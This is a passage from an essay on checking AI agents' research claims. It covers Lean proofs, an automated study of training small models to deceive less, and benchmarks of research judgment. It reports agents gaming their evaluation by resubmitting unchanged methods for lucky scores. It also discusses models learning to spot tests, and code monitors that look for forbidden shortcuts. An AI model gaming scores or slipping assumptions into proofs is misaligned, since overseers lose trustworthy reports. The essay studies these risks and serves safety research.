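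The missing words are easy to spot here, but a mistake can also be in a definition. If the agent's file defines a "prime" as any number greater than 1, the theorem can look exactly right and the same one-line proof still works, so a reader has to check the definitions as well as the statement. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, makes this easier because many mathematicians already use its definitions.

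An agent could also assume a stronger conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If n is odd and greater than 5, then n − 3 is even and at least 4, so it is the sum of two primes, and n is the sum of those two primes and 3. The reasoning is valid, but it proves the result only if the stronger conjecture is true.

Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. If the agent added an unproved assumption as an axiom, the list will include it, along with any use of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. But if the agent made the assumption one of the theorem's conditions, alongside legitimate ones such as "n is odd", the list won't include it. The evaluator therefore has to check both the list and the theorem's conditions.

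The local smoothing conjecture gives more opportunities for such mistakes because its statement is more complicated. Roughly, it limits the size of a wave over a period of time to a constant times the size of the wave's starting state, and the same constant has to work for every wave. A formal version that allowed a different constant for each wave would be nearly trivial, because anyone could choose a large enough constant after seeing the wave. The two versions differ only in whether "there is a constant" comes before or after "for every wave".

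Scientific American writes that Lean certification "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct. Much of the remaining doubt is about whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Four days after the October 6 release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for its formal statements. Translation has caused errors before. In May, a team at Meta announced that it had formalized 26 textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reported that the result was riddled with errors. Experts were satisfied, however, with the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and with later work by Axiom Math, a startup.

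Checking the statement still takes far less time than checking the proof. A reader might need to study a page or two of definitions instead of thousands of lines of argument. As with tests, it is safest for someone other than the agent to write the formal statement before the agent starts work.

### Agents that train models to deceive less

Alignment research has no equivalent of the kernel, but agents can still produce results that an evaluator can rerun. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The agents worked on small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

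For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, going through the same steps many times:

1. The agent chooses a method and describes it in a short paper without results. The system stores this version so that the agent can't change it later.
2. Two AI monitors check the code. One looks for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data, and the other checks that the code matches the paper.
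3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program tests the trained model and posts its score.

This already covers much of what an artifact standard would require, because the agent commits to a description before seeing the result and never reports its own score.

The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closes:

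gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score on an honesty test rises from 0.40 to 0.70, the method has closed half of the 0.60 gap to 1.00. Each behavior has three to five tests, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three tests averages 50%, but its geometric mean is zero. Agents therefore can't get a good score by improving on only some of the tests. The system also rejects methods that clearly make the model worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

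Chen and colleagues then tested the methods in ways the agents had not been able to optimize for:

- **Hidden test.** Each behavior had a test that the agents never saw. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this test for all ten behaviors.
- **Larger models.** The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.
- **Conversations.** Petri, an auditing tool, puts a model through simulated situations designed to provoke bad behavior, over one, three or five turns. The trained models did better than the originals in almost every case.

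The Petri result is particularly useful because the researchers made no choices based on it, whereas they had used the hidden test to choose which leading methods to examine further.

They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge makes it too high. They don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

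### What a rerun would confirm

The code and tests are public. An evaluator could retrain one of the small models in about half an hour, run the tests and compare the scores. Repeating this with several new seeds would also show how much of the winning score was due to luck.

Some agents tried to exploit that luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky repeat reached the top three for its behavior, but none became a method the researchers reported.

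To check a claim that a particular method works, an evaluator only needs to rerun that method. Repeating the whole search would cost more, up to $960 in model fees for each behavior (five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each). It would also confirm less, because the agents might find a different method the second time.

Another of the results would be much harder for outsiders to check. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt reached 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. An outside evaluator would need access to that early version to repeat the experiment. Without that access, an artifact standard would have to treat the claim as unsupported or rely on a third party who has it, as the AEA does for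 confidential data.

### Does a lower deception score mean less deception?

In this study, deception means that a model, under pressure, states something it "knows" to be false. A test can approximate this by asking the model the same factual question twice, first neutrally and then in a situation that rewards a false answer. If the answers differ, the test counts the second as deceptive.

Several changes in a model could lower its deception score. The model might have become more willing to tell the truth under pressure, which is what the researchers want. It might also have learned to give vague answers that the test doesn't count as lies, or to recognize situations that look like tests. A rerun would produce the same lower score in each case, so it wouldn't show which change had occurred.

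The extra tests make some of these explanations less likely. A model that had only learned the style of one test should do badly on a hidden test with different questions, and worse still in open conversations. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize for a single test, the improvement did not generalize. In the experiment on the early Opus model, they also rejected methods that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested.

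But test scores don't always predict how a model behaves in conversation. In one experiment, the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The new methods matched or beat the usual ones on the tests that the agents were optimizing. In the Petri conversations, however, the new method for power-seeking did much better than the usual one, while the new method for sycophancy did worse.

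The evidence therefore supports the claim that these methods make small models behave less deceptively in a range of short tests, but it is much weaker evidence that a model would be honest when people rely on it for real work. Chen and colleagues describe their tests as proxies for behavior in use, and they did not check whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

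### Which safety proposals are worth pursuing

Before any agent could work on deception, somebody had to decide that it was worth studying and that training a small model for 30 minutes was a useful way to study it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can make this kind of judgment. Each question shows a model two proposals for AI safety experiments and asks which one experienced researchers preferred.

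Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Researchers initially agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion. For the final test, they kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agreed with even these clearer judgments only 77% of the time.

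The AI models scored between 41% and 60%, where 50% is chance. Claude Fable 5 did best. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. Some errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

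Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

A reader of the online post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Better conditions might raise both scores, so the results don't show that models can't make this kind of judgment.

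The deeper problem is that the answers are opinions, and more time would not change that. Anyone with the data can rerun TASTE and confirm how often a model agrees with the researchers, but not whether the researchers were right. Carrying out both proposals would show what each experiment finds, but people would still have to decide which finding mattered more for safety.

Another test is whether models can judge if a proposal's method is sound, a narrower question than whether the proposal is worth pursuing. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge 1,099 real machine learning proposals before anyone ran the experiments. The models showed a persistent bias toward optimism, according to the summary of *SoundnessBench*.

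Poor judgment could do a lot of damage in automated safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Every script behind that work could run correctly, and the errors could still lead a company to believe that its next model is safe when it isn't.

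### The pull toward questions that are easy to run

An artifact standard could make this problem worse by changing what agents work on. Suppose an agent can either test whether a training method lowers the deception score of a small model, or study whether a way of monitoring today's models will still work on much more capable ones. The first project takes an afternoon and produces a script, while the second depends partly on arguments about systems that don't exist yet. If only claims with executable evidence count, an agent rewarded for accepted claims will choose the first project, even if the second matters far more.

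Nobody has measured this effect, because no research field has applied such a standard to agents. But the study of the ten behaviors shows how it could arise. Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing public tests, and they note that agents have nothing to optimize for when a failure is too new or rare to have a test. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work, since each experiment would take much longer than 30 minutes.

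The same example suggests that the pull exists even without an artifact standard. Tasks with a clear score are already the easiest to hand to an agent, because anyone can check the result. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that this is a reason to automate them. People would then have more time to decide which dangers to study, design new measures and interpret surprising results. But they might use the time for other things, and checking the agents' output could take up much of it.

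Another reply is to require different evidence for different claims:

| Claim | Evidence to require | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | A Lean proof and a list of its axioms | Whether the formal statement matches the prose |
| A method lowers a deception score | Code, logs and a rerun with new seeds | Whether the score measures deception |
| A safety method will work on the next model | A written argument and a dated prediction | Whether the argument is convincing, until the model arrives |
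| One proposal is better than another | Independent expert scores, with disagreements shown | Which proposal to fund |

The dated prediction would make a claim that nobody can test now testable later. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar, a system that learns from past generations of models to predict which failures the next generation will have.

This would relax the strict rule by letting some claims count without executable evidence. Each claim could carry a label describing what the evaluator tested, so that readers don't confuse the two kinds. For the deception result, the label might read: "We regenerated the scores on four tests with three new seeds. We did not test the model in real use or after further training." A forecast would be labeled "argument only", which is more informative than "unsupported".

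Labels can fail if readers ignore them or assume, as they might with a badge, that the evaluator confirmed every claim in the paper. Labels also don't change agents' incentive to choose easy questions. If a company rewards only tested claims, its agents will still avoid the others. The company could set aside part of the agents' budget for questions without a runnable test and have experts judge the answers, but the experts would probably disagree often, as the researchers in TASTE did.
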